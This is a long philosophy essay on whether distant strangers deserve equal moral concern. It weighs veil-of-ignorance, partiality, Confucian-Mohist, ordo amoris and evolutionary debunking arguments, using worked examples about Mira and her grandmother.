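The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls developed this exercise of imagining oneself in someone else's position into a theory of fair rules. On this approach, a rule is fair if people would choose it for their own benefit from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who they will be. Suppose that each person can give up 10 units of wellbeing to bring a stranger 100. Someone equally likely to be the giver or the receiver can expect to gain

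½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45

units on average from a rule that people give. Without the rule they gain nothing, so they would choose it. (This is Harsanyi's version. Rawls did not let people behind the veil rely on such probabilities, and he designed the veil mainly for members of a single society.)

A critic can object that the equal odds already contain the conclusion. If p is the chance of being the receiver, the rule benefits the chooser when

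100p > 10(1 − p), or p/(1 − p) > 0.1,

that is, when p is greater than one in eleven. Now consider someone with no veil at all, who gives a stranger a weight of w compared with themselves. They will make the same sacrifice when 100w > 10, or w > 0.1. The odds p/(1 − p) do the same job as the weight w, and odds of one to one are the same as a weight of 1. Mira gives a child abroad 0.02 of the weight she gives her daughter, so she chooses between them as if she had about a 2 per cent chance of being the child abroad and a 98 per cent chance of being her daughter. For her grandmother, the chance of being the child abroad would be about 0.2 per cent. To tell either of them to set it at 50 per cent is to tell her to count the two children equally.

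Defenders of the veil can justify equal odds by arguing that nobody earns their place of birth, so a fair rule shouldn't favour people because of it. This is plausible, but it is a moral premise about fairness. Someone who accepts it already accepts most of what the veil was supposed to establish. The veil is still useful for working out what impartiality requires. For example, people behind it might let parents favour their own children if children generally do better that way.

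Outside the veil of ignorance, many people in rich countries can be almost certain that they will only ever give. The rule takes 10 units from them each time and brings them nothing. They would have agreed to it if they hadn't known their position, but the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical agreement is not an actual one. Their own generosity also wouldn't have saved them if they had been born poor, because they would have depended on other people's.

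People who really are unsure of their future have a selfish reason to support the rule if their risk is high enough. A farmer on a flood plain with a 20 per cent chance of needing rescue gains 12 units on average, while someone with a 5 per cent chance loses 4.5. The philosophers Sterri and Moen similarly explain our special duties in emergencies as a form of informal insurance. One objection in the study guide is that such a scheme leaves out everyone who cannot return the help, including infants, severely disabled people and the global poor. The scheme also gives the wrong reason for helping. If robots would free people whose feet were stuck in railway tracks in return for people fishing the robots' paperclips out of puddles, members of the scheme would have the same kind of reason to save a paperclip as to save a child.

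Distant strangers by definition cannot return a favour, so the self-interested version of the argument gives little support to concern for them. The version with equal odds supports fully equal concern, but only if one already thinks that fairness requires it.

### Learning from past exclusions

The remaining argument is inductive. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, observe that communities could have prevented or reduced many historical atrocities if they had cared more about people of other races, nationalities, sexualities and genders. They mainly want to extend concern to all beings that can feel, but the same reasoning applies to living foreigners. Past societies gave many people little or no weight and usually saw nothing wrong with it, but later generations judged these exclusions to be terrible mistakes. We mostly see nothing wrong with giving distant strangers little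 weight, so we may well be making the same kind of mistake.

One problem is that we choose examples from the exclusions people now regret. Suppose people in 1700 excluded twenty kinds of being from their concern, and their descendants have since reversed eight of these exclusions. Every exclusion on a list of those regretted today would be a mistake, although even by present standards only eight of the twenty were. Present standards are also open to doubt, because even a society whose values changed at random would regret many of its ancestors' choices.

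We can partly avoid the first problem by looking only at living humans. It is hard to think of a group that a society came to treat as equals and later had good reason to wish it hadn't. But once a society includes a group, the group's members help judge whether including them was right, and they are unlikely to say no. So we should expect little regret even if some inclusions were mistakes. These members' opinions are still valuable, since they or their families know what exclusion was like.

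The induction is also limited because people regret slavery, conquest, torture and unequal laws, but hardly anyone regrets that parents in 1700 fed their own children before feeding strangers. It is good evidence that we shouldn't harm distant people or treat their suffering as nothing, but little evidence that we should count them equally. Anthis and Paez themselves define an expansion of the moral circle in a way that allows particular expansions to be mistakes.

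The argument is more useful if we ask why past exclusions were wrong. Many rested on false beliefs about the people excluded, and many benefited those who did the excluding. Someone who ignores famine appeals because they assume poor people are used to losing children, and who spends the money on a better car, shows both of these warning signs. Mira's grandmother shows at most the first, since she gained nothing by giving her coins to the widow.

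Anthis and Paez also point out that the utilitarian philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were ahead of their time in opposing slavery and arguing for the equality of women, the decriminalisation of homosexuality and concern for animals. If their method of counting everyone affected got these issues right early, perhaps we should trust it about distant strangers. But this is a small sample, picked for its successes. Mill also defended despotism as a way of ruling peoples he called barbarians. Schultz notes that Sidgwick, who formulated the axiom of benevolence, suggested that we should be kinder to people of our own race than to others. An admirer could say that Mill and Sidgwick failed to apply their own principle. That may be true, but if we credit the principle with its supporters' good judgements, we should also hold at least some of their bad ones against it.

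### Acting on a doubtful argument

Some concern for distant strangers is easy to support. A person need only think that a drowning child matters more than muddy clothes, or that their own family would have a claim on rich foreigners in a famine. Equal concern requires the further premise that one's relation to a person is not itself a reason to give them more weight. The strong principle, the charge of arbitrariness and the argument from equal odds behind the veil all rely on some form of that premise, so they are not three independent reasons to believe in equal concern. If people have special duties to those close to them, that is a problem for all three.

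Someone who doubts the premise may still give it some chance of being true. Anthis and Paez present their own case as a decision under moral uncertainty, and the grandmother's choice can be treated the same way. Suppose she gives her family a weight of 1, neighbours 0.2 and children abroad 0.002, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone should have a weight of 1. On average, a neighbour then has a weight of about 0.208 and a child abroad about 0.012. Her coins do thirty times as much good overseas, so giving there has a value of 0.36, compared with 0.208 for giving to a neighbour, and she sends them to the famine appeal. Even a chance of half a per cent would be enough to change her mind.

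That seems too easy, and it depends on how we describe the rival view. Equal concern gives everyone the same weight, but it doesn't settle whether to raise strangers to her family's level or lower her family to theirs. If everyone instead had a weight of 0.002, she would send the coins abroad only if she were more than 70 per cent sure of equal concern. On either description, her uncertainty gives her a reason to move towards Mira's view, but it doesn't determine how far she should go.

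## Arguments for giving more weight to those nearby

If there are good reasons to put nearby people first, moral uncertainty can move Mira towards her grandmother's view as well as her grandmother towards Mira's. Some of the reasons people offer support the conclusion that strangers count for nothing, others that they count for less, and others that they count just as much as anyone but that each person has extra duties to their own people. Someone can easily go from "I must feed my own child first" to "other people's children are no concern of mine" without noticing that the argument has changed.

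Giving doesn't reveal why a person favours those nearby. The grandmother might help the widow because she thinks a child abroad counts for less, or because she thinks the two count equally but she owes more to a neighbour. Moral weight measures what she would give up for the child, so it is low in both cases. We learn more by asking what harm she would be willing to do to a stranger. Her weights are 1 for her own daughter and 0.002 for a child abroad. If she acted on these alone, she would spare her daughter a bout of malaria by passing it on to as many as 499 children overseas. The suggestion would horrify her, which makes sense if she thinks strangers count equally and she has an extra duty to help her daughter, because a duty to help one person doesn't permit her to harm another. She could instead think that strangers count for less and accept a separate rule against harming anyone, but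 that rule would then have to explain most of her decency towards them.

### One thought too many

Lange (2022) notes that some philosophers come to partiality by starting from the role of personal commitments in a good life, while others find impartiality compelling but cannot give up the conviction that they should favour certain people.

In his 1976 essay *Persons, Character and Morality*, Bernard Williams discusses a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might defend him by saying that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams thought that a man who reasoned this way would have "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped he would think only that she was his wife. Williams also argued that people need deep attachments to have any reason to go on living, so if morality required them to treat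 these attachments as one consideration among millions, they would have to give up whatever made them care about anything, including morality.

The case shows less about distant strangers than it may seem to. The man saves one life whichever way he swims, so even someone who counts everyone equally can let him choose his wife. This leaves open whether he may let thirty strangers drown to save her, or buy her a necklace with money that would have saved a stranger. The case also depends on the marriage. "She's my wife" fully explains his choice, but "she's from my country" would sound odd from a man who had never met either of the two people in the water.

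In his 1997 article *Relationships and Responsibilities*, Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing a friendship for its own sake partly means seeing your friend's needs as giving you reasons to act that other people's similar needs don't. If a man said that he treasured his brother but saw no more reason to help him than to help anyone else, we would doubt that he treasured him. So if people have good reason to value their relationships, they also have special responsibilities to the people in them. This answers the charge that favouring one's own child is as arbitrary as ignoring pain that falls on a Tuesday, because parents have reason to value being parents and nobody has that kind of reason to value Tuesdays.

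Scheffler argues that special duties arise only from relationships people have good reason to value, so someone can't claim special duties to members of their race just because they value belonging to it. This leaves us to argue about which relationships qualify. He also considers a complaint from outsiders. Suppose ten prosperous families become friends and promise to help one another first. They gain the pleasure of friendship and a stronger claim to each other's help. A poor family outside the group gets neither, and the ten families now give it lower priority. Scheffler thinks this complaint has force, but not enough to show that special responsibilities are an illusion.

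None of this establishes how much more we owe to those close to us. Cottingham (1998), in *Impartiality*, finds the same gap in the Kantian tradition, which bases impartiality on equal respect for persons but tends to leave open how much partiality it allows. The Aristotelian tradition defends partiality as part of virtues such as friendship, which people need in order to develop fully. But a generous friend can also be generous to others, and Aristotle's virtues include no rule for weighing the claims of friends against those of others.

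### Mencius and the Mohists

Confucians and Mohists had a similar dispute in China more than two thousand years ago. Mozi, who taught in the fifth century BC, blamed wars, robberies and feuds on people who cared about their own state or family at the expense of others. He recommended *jian ai*, usually translated as "impartial care" or "universal love". He thought people should regard others' states and families as they regard their own.

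Mozi argued that even his critics preferred impartial people when it mattered. He imagined a man leaving on a dangerous mission who must entrust his parents, wife and children to a friend. One candidate cares for his friends' families as he does for his own. The other thinks this is impossible and lets his friends go hungry. Mozi said anyone would choose the impartial friend. But he offers the traveller a poor choice, since the partial friend neglects even his friends. An ordinary loyal friend, who puts friends above strangers, might suit the traveller better than either, because the impartial friend might give the family's rice to hungrier people down the road.

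Mencius, the leading Confucian of the following century, complained that impartial care amounted to having no father. He defended graded love, in which we owe the most to our parents and less to other people as the connection grows weaker. He still thought strangers mattered, and said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and distress. He also advised a king to care for the old people in his own family and then extend this care to the old people in others. For Confucians, wider concern grows out of love of family. They would expect someone who tried to care about everyone equally, without first learning to love their parents, to care little about anyone.

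The Mohist Yi Zhi proposed, as a compromise, that love has no degrees but that we should begin by practising it on our parents. Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi believed that people love a neighbour's baby as much as their brother's. He also pointed out that Yi Zhi had given his parents an expensive burial, although Mohists preached cheap ones. Mencius thought Yi Zhi was trying to live by both a doctrine of equal love and his natural feelings, though the two had different roots.

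Mencius's question about the baby is about what people feel. Yi Zhi could have admitted that people feel more for some than for others and still maintained that everyone counts equally. But he also needed to explain why we should then begin with our parents.

### The order of love

About seven hundred years later, Augustine offered an explanation in *De doctrina christiana*. "All men are to be loved equally", he wrote, but nobody can help them all. Suppose you can give something to only one person, and two people come to you who are equally needy and equally close. You could do nothing fairer than draw lots. Augustine thought that time, place and circumstance had already drawn lots by bringing some people closer to us, so we should pay special regard to them, even though they matter no more than people far away.

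Drawing lots is fair only if everyone has a similar chance. A rich village might have a hundred households that can each help one person and only five people who need help, while a poor village has five such households and a hundred people in need. If households help only people nearby, all five people in the rich village get help, but ninety-five people in the poor village get none, even though ninety-five rich households could still help. Augustine's example also assumed that the two people had equal need. When one needs help far more than the other, drawing lots is no longer the fairest way to choose.

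Augustine elsewhere defined virtue as *ordo amoris*, the order of love, and the phrase entered the news at the end of January 2025. According to *What is the ‘ordo amoris’?* (2025), by the Catholic news agency CNA, US Vice President J. D. Vance told Fox News of an old and "very Christian" idea that "you love your family, and then you love your neighbor", then your community, then your fellow citizens, and "after that you can focus and prioritize the rest of the world". He accused the far left of inverting this order. When the British politician and academic Rory Stewart called this view more pagan than Christian, Vance told him to look up *ordo amoris* and asked whether Stewart really thought he owed the same duties to a stranger thousands of miles away as to his own children.

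Read literally, Vance's list would have Americans help foreigners only after meeting every need at home, which will never happen. He probably meant something weaker, since he also said that putting fellow citizens first didn't mean hating outsiders. His question to Stewart supports only a weaker claim, because nearly everyone thinks parents owe more to their own children, including people who think strangers count equally. The question also gives little reason to favor compatriots, because most Americans are strangers to one another and many live thousands of miles apart. A better argument for Vance is that elected leaders have a duty to the people they represent, as lawyers do to their clients. But that duty comes with holding office, so it doesn't apply to Mira.

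In a letter to the bishops of the United States on 10 February (*Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Bishops*, 2025), Pope Francis criticised the government's programme of mass deportations. Without naming Vance, he wrote that Christian love is not "a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people. He said we discover the true *ordo amoris* by meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan, on love that builds "a fraternity open to all, without exception".

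Francis rejected the whole picture of rings, in which love starts close to home and spreads outwards. He thought that a relationship with everyone, especially the poorest, is part of what makes us persons. If he was right, someone who follows Scheffler in basing duties on relationships can't assume that we have no relationship with people overseas. But Francis didn't claim that parents owe a stranger's child as much as their own, and he accepted that a nation may protect itself from violent criminals. He and Vance disagreed about whether foreigners must wait their turn, but it isn't clear that they disagreed about whether special duties exist.

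Neither man changed his position. At the end of the month, Vance (2025), in *Remarks by the Vice President at the National Catholic Prayer Breakfast*, called himself a "baby Catholic" who didn't know everything about the faith. He said his goal was "not to litigate" with the Pope over who was right, and that he would keep stating his views on immigration because he thought this served the American people.

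Both men could find support in the thirteenth-century writings of Thomas Aquinas. In *Question 31. Beneficence*, published in translation by New Advent, Aquinas argues that we should generally do most for those closest to us, just as a fire gives most heat to whatever is next to it. But he distinguishes several kinds of closeness, such as kinship, citizenship and shared faith, and thinks we should give each person the kind of help that fits the connection. In battle, for example, a soldier should help a comrade he doesn't know before a relative who is fighting for the enemy.

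Aquinas also says that we should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before our own father, if our father's need is less urgent. When one person is closer and the other needier, he thinks we can't decide whom to help by a general rule and need "the judgment of a prudent man". So he would have rejected the formula that multiplies a person's weight by the benefit, though he agreed that closeness and need both matter. The people in the famine appeal were starving and the widow probably was not, so his exception may well have applied to the famine victims.

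The theologian Stephen Pope (2026), in *Revisiting the Ordo Amoris*, points out that Augustine also compared love to a fire, but stressed that it catches nearby things first and then spreads to distant ones. He adds that the limits on what one person can do are a poor excuse for governments, which can help far more people. The editor R. R. Reno had defended Vance on the grounds that we cannot love every neighbour equally. Pope agreed, but replied, in a passage quoted by Contending Modernities, that this "does not justify loving only our own people". He thus distinguished giving strangers lower priority from excluding them altogether, which the public argument had confused.

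### Partial habits for everyone's good

Someone who believes in impartiality can accept much of this and justify it on impartial grounds. The philosopher Brad Hooker, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality, distinguishes between applying moral rules impartially, making each decision out of impartial benevolence, and having rules that an impartial judge would approve. A rule that tells parents to look after their own children could meet the third standard even though parents who follow it are not deciding impartially.

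There are good reasons to expect children to fare better overall when parents put their own children first. Parents are nearby, know what their children need, and love them enough to get up at three in the morning to care for them. If everyone instead tried to help whichever child needed them most, they would spend much of their time finding out which child that was, and many children would miss meals.

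Peter Railton developed this reply in a 1984 paper. In his example, Juan and his wife Linda live in different cities and usually meet every other week. One week she sounds low, so he decides to make an extra trip. He could instead have sent the fare to Oxfam to help dig a well in a drought-stricken village, which might have done more good, even allowing for her unhappiness and his guilt. Railton answers that Juan may still have the best character for him to have. A man who could easily leave his wife miserable might do less good over his lifetime than one who sometimes makes an extra trip. Juan doesn't calculate before he books the ticket, but he would try to change if he learned that his way of loving people was making the world worse.

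This kind of argument also limits partiality. In 1988, Robert Goodin compared special duties to a hospital's practice of assigning patients to particular doctors. Patients get better care this way, but a doctor who sees another doctor's patient collapse must still help. On this view, parents in a malarial village are responsible for protecting their children, but many can't afford nets, so the responsibility passes to people who can. Mira may put her daughter first, but by the same argument she also has a duty to help the children abroad.

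It's less clear that the argument captures what partialists value. Imagine a government that could make children slightly happier on average by reassigning babies at birth to the parents who suited them best. An impartialist would probably oppose the scheme because of the distress and mistrust it would cause. Most parents would object because the baby is theirs, regardless of those effects. If the government found a drug that removed the distress, the impartialist's objection would weaken, but the parents' would not. Linda might also be uneasy to learn that Juan's love for her had to pass a test of its effects on the world, even if it passed easily.

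The impartialist can reply that what justifies an act needn't be what motivates it, so Juan can act out of love for Linda rather than for the general good. That is a fair answer to Williams, but Scheffler's claim was also about reasons. He thinks a relationship gives people reasons whether or not such relationships benefit everyone. The two sides can agree about nearly everything Juan should do in ordinary life and still disagree about why he should do it. The disagreement affects what people do when the stakes for strangers are very high and the benefit to someone close is small, as is often the case when the alternative is donating malaria nets.

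### What wide concern costs people close by

One argument for narrower concern that doesn't rely on the value of relationships is that nobody can be obligated to widen their concern, because a person's obligations follow from what they already care about. On this view, if the grandmother doesn't care much about strangers, she has no moral reason to start. Making herself care could even be wrong by her present values, just as taking a pill that made him want to murder would be wrong by Gandhi's.

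If present values settle what people ought to do, Mira also has no obligation to narrow her concern, and she has good reason to avoid doing so. The argument also assumes that a person's values are just a list of weights. The grandmother cares about fairness and about keeping her opinions consistent, and on reflection she may or may not find that these values already commit her to caring more about strangers than she does now.

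Concern for distant strangers can also make people unhappy. They think about suffering they can barely reduce, give up things they would have enjoyed, and quarrel with others who care about the same people but want to help them differently. A critic could conclude that they would be better off caring less. But someone who does care would see these troubles as signs that the problem is hard, not as reasons to stop. Forgetting about malaria would help her sleep better, but it wouldn't prevent any of the children's deaths that trouble her.

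The most interesting drawback of caring about distant strangers is that it makes someone a less valuable ally to their friends. If your friend cares only about a small circle that includes you, you can expect a good share of their time and money. A friend who also cares about millions of strangers has less to spare for you. This argument generalizes the flaw in Mozi's story about the traveller.

How much an ally's wider concern costs depends on who you are. Let 1 be the good that a pound usually does in the village, so that it does 30 abroad. The grandmother values sending a pound overseas at 0.002 × 30 = 0.06, so she will spend it on her daughter if it does more than 0.06 units of good there. A neighbour has a weight of 0.2, so the pound must do more than 0.3. The same calculation for Mira, and for someone who gives everyone a weight of 1, produces these thresholds:

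| Giver | Least good a pound must do for the giver's daughter | Least good it must do for a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Mira | 0.6 | 3 |
| Impartial giver | 30 | 30 |

If Mira gives by her own weights instead of her grandmother's, her daughter loses only things that do less good than usual, such as a fourth pair of shoes. Her neighbours lose much more, because ordinary help to them, worth about 1, no longer passes the test. The widow therefore has good reason to prefer the grandmother as an ally. An impartial giver would disappoint even their own daughter in anything short of an emergency. So the argument from alliances is strong against equal concern, but a moderate widening of concern mostly reduces help to people in the middle rings, such as neighbours.

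It also accounts only for the interests of people who are already close to a giver. Alice loses if her friend Bob cares about strangers, but she gains if the far more numerous people she has never met do, because she is a stranger to them. Behind a veil of ignorance, she might well want everyone to care about strangers. Once she knows that she has a good income in a safe country, and so seldom needs help from abroad, self-interest is likely to make her prefer that Bob care mainly about his friends. If she and her friends are poor, she might gladly accept less devotion from Bob in return for the concern of rich foreigners.

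People with narrow concern also worry that those with wide concern will use taxes to make them pay for helping distant strangers. People with wide concern can make a similar complaint, because their taxes mostly help people at home who are much richer than the world's poorest, and they may think most of that money is wasted. A defender of those taxes can answer that the welfare system would also support these taxpayers if they fell on hard times, and that it helps keep the peace in their own country. Any difference in values can lead people to coerce each other, though people do have more to fight over as they adopt more causes.

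Friends may also judge a person's wide concern by what it seems to reveal about them. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* cites research finding that people can be suspicious of someone who helps distant strangers at the expense of those close by. But when nobody close loses by it, they often see such a person as more trustworthy and admirable. Mira's nets may even make her a more attractive friend, as long as the widow isn't left without heat.

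### Organ donors and effective altruists

If people had a fixed amount of concern, any increase for strangers would mean less for someone else. The same study is relevant because it compared two groups who do much more for strangers than most people do. The 65 "extraordinary altruists" had all donated a kidney to a stranger, and eight had also donated liver or bone marrow. The researchers had independent confirmation of the donations. The 119 self-identified effective altruists came mostly through the movement's own online channels. The controls were 176 people from the general population, chosen to resemble the altruists in nationality, age and gender.

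All participants completed the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which measures concern for each kind of being separately, so they could express more concern for one group without expressing less for another. They also answered questionnaires about loyalty, fairness and other values, and about two parts of utilitarianism: helping people impartially, and accepting harm to a few for the good of many.

Effective altruists and donors both showed more concern than the controls for people beyond friends and family, even villains. The donors' ratings for friends and family didn't differ significantly from the controls', but the effective altruists' were lower. Effective altruists also put less value on loyalty to family. They were much more willing to accept harming a few people to benefit many, scoring about one standard deviation above the controls, which might worry their friends more than small lapses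 in attention would.

The donors' answers are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern to divide. The donors expressed more concern overall than the controls, and the researchers found no kind of being that they cared about significantly less. The effective altruists also expressed more concern overall than the controls, so caring about strangers didn't require them to give friends and family lower ratings. Their philosophy is a more likely explanation, since many of them believe that friends and family shouldn't get special treatment. That philosophy may also appeal more to people who were already less attached to their families. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so the study can't show whether anyone's feelings changed.

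The evidence about the donors has weaknesses too. There were only 65 of them, so the researchers could have missed a small difference. A donor who had come to love her family slightly less might also still give them the scale's top rating. Most of the donors were women and most of the effective altruists were men, which may account for part of the contrast between the groups.

The results on loyalty are relevant to the Confucian idea that concern for strangers grows from attachments closer to home. Donors valued loyalty to their groups more than the controls did on one of the two questionnaires, but scored lower on the other, which asked about loyalty in general. In all three samples, people who valued group loyalty more tended to be more favourable towards helping others regardless of distance. But on several measures, people who valued family loyalty more tended to support such impartial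 helping less. If concern for strangers does grow from closer attachments, these results suggest that it grows more from ties to the community than from ties to the family, where Mencius thought it began.

Even if concern for others can grow without limit, people have only so much money and time, and only so many kidneys, to give. A woman who has given a kidney to a stranger has none to spare if her brother needs one ten years later. Donors' accounts of their own feelings don't establish what the people close to them lose in practice. The study cites earlier research that asked donors' friends and partners about this, and they did not report that their relationships were any worse.

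## Whether its origin discredits concern for strangers

Mira's grandmother might stop arguing about what Mira owes the widow and say, "You only care about those children because people taught you to." She would have a point. Mira grew up in a safe, rich country whose openness to strangers may come partly from medieval marriage rules, and a charity's film made her cry at school. If she had grown up in her grandmother's time, she too would probably have given her money to the widow.

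All of this could be true without counting against Mira's concern. Mira also believes that washing her hands between patients prevents infections, because her nursing school taught her so. A few centuries ago she would have believed something else. This doesn't discredit her belief, because the school passed on what other people had learned by testing it. Calling a belief an artefact of culture describes what caused it. This becomes an objection only if we add that such causes produce beliefs whether or not the beliefs are true.

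Philosophers call an argument that combines these two claims a *debunking argument*. In 2011 Guy Kahane gave it a standard form, which Cofnas also uses. In plain words, it runs:

- Causal premise: process X explains why a person believes p.
- Epistemic premise: X does not track the truth about p.
- Conclusion: the person's belief in p is unjustified.

Kahane (2014) stresses in *Evolution and Impartiality* that debunking can take away our reasons for a belief but cannot show that the belief is mistaken. Someone who picks an exam answer by tossing a coin may still be right. Kahane also denies that people who have all lost their reasons can carry on as before. If the members of a cult disagree about what makes their leader great, and then discover that they admire him only because of brainwashing, they should conclude that they have no reason to think him great, rather than resume their disagreement.

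Most of the difficulty lies in the epistemic premise. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, points out that he knows the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old only because he trusts the experts in his society. In most societies, people who trusted the experts got its age wrong. He still counts his belief as knowledge because the experts in his own society had a reliable way of finding out. On this view, the grandmother has to show both that Mira absorbed her concern from the people around her and that those people had no good way of arriving at it.

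### Street's dilemma

In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Sharon Street used evolution to challenge nearly all moral beliefs, if we understand them as moral realists do, as beliefs about truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers and should return favours. Street argues that we make such judgements largely because ancestors with these tendencies left more descendants. She then asks realists how natural selection relates to the moral truths they believe in.

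If natural selection shaped our moral beliefs without regard to moral truth, only luck could have made them true. Suppose it settled people's answers to ten yes-or-no moral questions in this way. On average they would get five right, and the chance of getting all ten right would be 1 in 1,024. A realist can reply that natural selection did favor true moral beliefs, because our ancestors did better if they could perceive moral truths. But this is a scientific hypothesis, and a simpler one is that moral beliefs spread because they helped people leave descendants. Parents who felt obliged to feed their children left more descendants than parents who did not, whether or not the obligation was real.

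According to Kahane, Street argues that moral realism and our evolutionary history together imply that we have no moral knowledge. Since we do have some, she reasons, we should reject realism unless we reject the theory of evolution. She prefers an antirealist view on which moral truths depend on what people value.

Street may have overstated how much evolution explains. Male lions kill cubs that their mates had with earlier partners, and she suggests that if we had evolved as lions did, we would judge the killing of children very differently. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, replies that the mothers, fathers and children would object for equally natural reasons. There is some evidence that male chimpanzees routinely kill infants, so our own ancestors may have had the same impulse, yet no human society tolerates acting on it.

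Cofnas also objects that kin selection could give each of us an urge to favour our own relatives, but it is not obvious why it would lead us to believe that *everyone* should favour theirs. The grandmother has the urge and also believes the general rule. She thinks the famine victims' neighbours should put the victims first, although this does nothing to spread her own genes. So evolution may explain her love for her family much better than it explains her belief in the rule.

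### Trying to debunk only one side

If Street is right, the realist has as much trouble defending the grandmother's priorities as Mira's. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 that the challenge applies to partiality but not to *universal benevolence*, Sidgwick's axiom that everyone's good counts equally. They agree with Street that evolution undermines most common moral beliefs, including the belief that we may put ourselves and our families first. But someone who believed in universal benevolence would have given food and effort to other people's children, so natural selection cannot have favoured the belief. They think people reach it by reasoning. The ability to reason spread because it helped our ancestors solve practical problems, but it also lets people discover truths that don't help them survive, such as those of higher mathematics.

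This argument would give Sidgwick the answer to egoism that he never found. It would give less support to Mira, who gives a child abroad a fiftieth of the weight she gives her daughter. If the argument works, she should weigh the two children equally, and evolution has distorted her priorities as well as her grandmother's.

Kahane is willing to grant that evolution explains partiality and not universal benevolence, but he objects that the argument also undermines beliefs about well-being that its supporters need. Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally without specifying what that good is, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that it has no content until we add a theory of well-being. Mira buys nets because malaria makes children suffer and die. But if evolution explains any belief about value, it explains the belief that suffering is bad, since creatures that enjoyed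 being injured would have left few descendants. By the standard that de Lazari-Radek and Singer apply to partiality, we would then have no justification for thinking that suffering is bad. A few theories of well-being might survive, such as the view that a good life consists of contemplating deep philosophical truths, but someone who combined that view with universal benevolence might send the malarial village philosophy books instead of nets.

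They also can't easily say that evolution explains partiality but not our view that suffering is bad, because natural selection must have favoured the two together. An urge to put one's own children first would have been useless to parents who didn't know that hunger and injury were bad for their children.

Any reply that saves our belief that suffering is bad from the charge that evolution misled us seems to save partiality as well. A defender could claim that reason independently confirms that suffering is bad, but many parents would say that reason also confirms that they should put their own children first. Some philosophers think we may rely on our firmest moral convictions when we judge whether evolution misled us. If suffering really is bad, then natural selection happened to lead us to the truth when it made us think so. A grandmother who is firmly convinced that she owes more to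 her daughter than to a stranger can likewise conclude that natural selection led her to the truth.

Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, disputes this link. He argues that a creature that hates pain already has enough motive to avoid it, and gains little from also believing that pain is bad. So the hatred, rather than the belief, needs explaining. Kahane and Street assume that injuries hurt from the start and that creatures that minded the pain survived better. Bramble suggests instead that creatures have always hated pain because it really is bad for them, and that natural selection favoured those that happened to feel pain when injured.

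He concedes that the belief would be undermined if our hatred of pain and pain's connection with injury had evolved together. He finds this unlikely because pain seems to deserve our hatred in a way that an arbitrary feeling would not. But creatures that evolved to hate a feeling would probably also think that it deserved their hatred. A mother could likewise say that her child seems to deserve special care in a way that an arbitrary child does not. If how things seem can support the belief that pain is bad, it can presumably support some partiality too.

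### Egoism escapes as well

Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, points out that another unwelcome view survives the evolutionary argument. This is rational egoism, which holds that each person has reason to promote *only* their own good. Natural selection would not have favoured that belief, because people who cared nothing for their children would have left few descendants. It favoured a mixture of concern for oneself and one's kin. Pure egoism is therefore at least as safe from the argument as universal benevolence. The fact that looking after oneself helps people survive does not discredit egoism, since arithmetic also helps people survive and nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 for that reason.

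If we kept only the beliefs that natural selection would not have favoured, we would end up with a strange collection:

| Belief | Would it have helped our ancestors' genes to spread? | Would we keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| We should favour ourselves, our relatives and our allies | Yes | No |
| Suffering is bad | Yes, though Bramble disagrees | No |
| We should promote only our own good | No | Yes |
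| We should count everyone's good equally | No | Yes |
| Contemplating philosophical truths is what makes life good | No | Yes |

The fact that a belief was useless to our ancestors is poor evidence that reason produced it, because people can also pick up useless beliefs by mistake or from a persuasive teacher.

Crisp once defended both egoism and benevolence, but he now finds egoism less secure. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants would waste value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants sacrifice their own good for others and think it doesn't matter who benefits. He finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the wasteful people than that of the unselfish ones. Egoism also depends on the idea of a self that lasts through time, which he has come to doubt, partly through reading Parfit. Most of this reasoning is about value and personal identity, and it would be just as strong if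 we knew nothing about evolution.

It also does little to undermine the grandmother's view, because she does not put the widow first for her own benefit. Crisp allows that partiality to friends and relatives may be a reason in its own right. Sidgwick denied it is self-evident that parents have a stronger duty to their own children than to other people they could make just as happy. Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree. He thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when equally competent people disagree with them, whether they believe in impartiality or oppose it.

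### How universal benevolence could have arisen

The case for exempting universal benevolence also requires that no other explanation undermine it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer set three conditions for giving a moral intuition the highest possible trust. It should seem self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers should independently agree, and there should be no plausible way to explain it as the product of evolution or another process that doesn't track the truth. Cofnas objects that they look for evolutionary explanations and hardly consider any others.

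Cofnas also doubts that careful thinkers have independently agreed on impartial concern. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite versions of the Golden Rule from Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist texts. Cofnas replies that most rabbinic commentators took the "neighbour" in Leviticus to be a fellow Jew, that the Confucians rejected impartial concern, and that a rule against treating others as you would hate to be treated does not require you to count everyone's good equally. Moral teachers in many places wanted people to behave better, and could easily have discovered that it helps to ask them to imagine being in someone else's position.

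Cofnas then sketches how belief in universal benevolence might have arisen in late eighteenth-century Britain, whether or not it is true. People evolved a capacity for sympathy, probably because it made them help their relatives and partners. They also become more open to outsiders when they feel safe, as Buchanan and Powell argue. After winning the Seven Years' War in 1763, Britain was unusually rich and hard to attack, and its merchants were increasingly trading with foreigners out of self-interest. British philosophers, like most people, disliked being inconsistent. Once they felt some sympathy for people of other races and for animals, they had to explain why Britain enslaved those people and why a horse's pain mattered less than a baby's. Jeremy Bentham concluded that what matters is whether a creature can suffer. Other thinkers had reached impartial concern for human beings through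 religion, as Mira's uncle did. Mozi, for instance, reasoned that Heaven treats all people alike.

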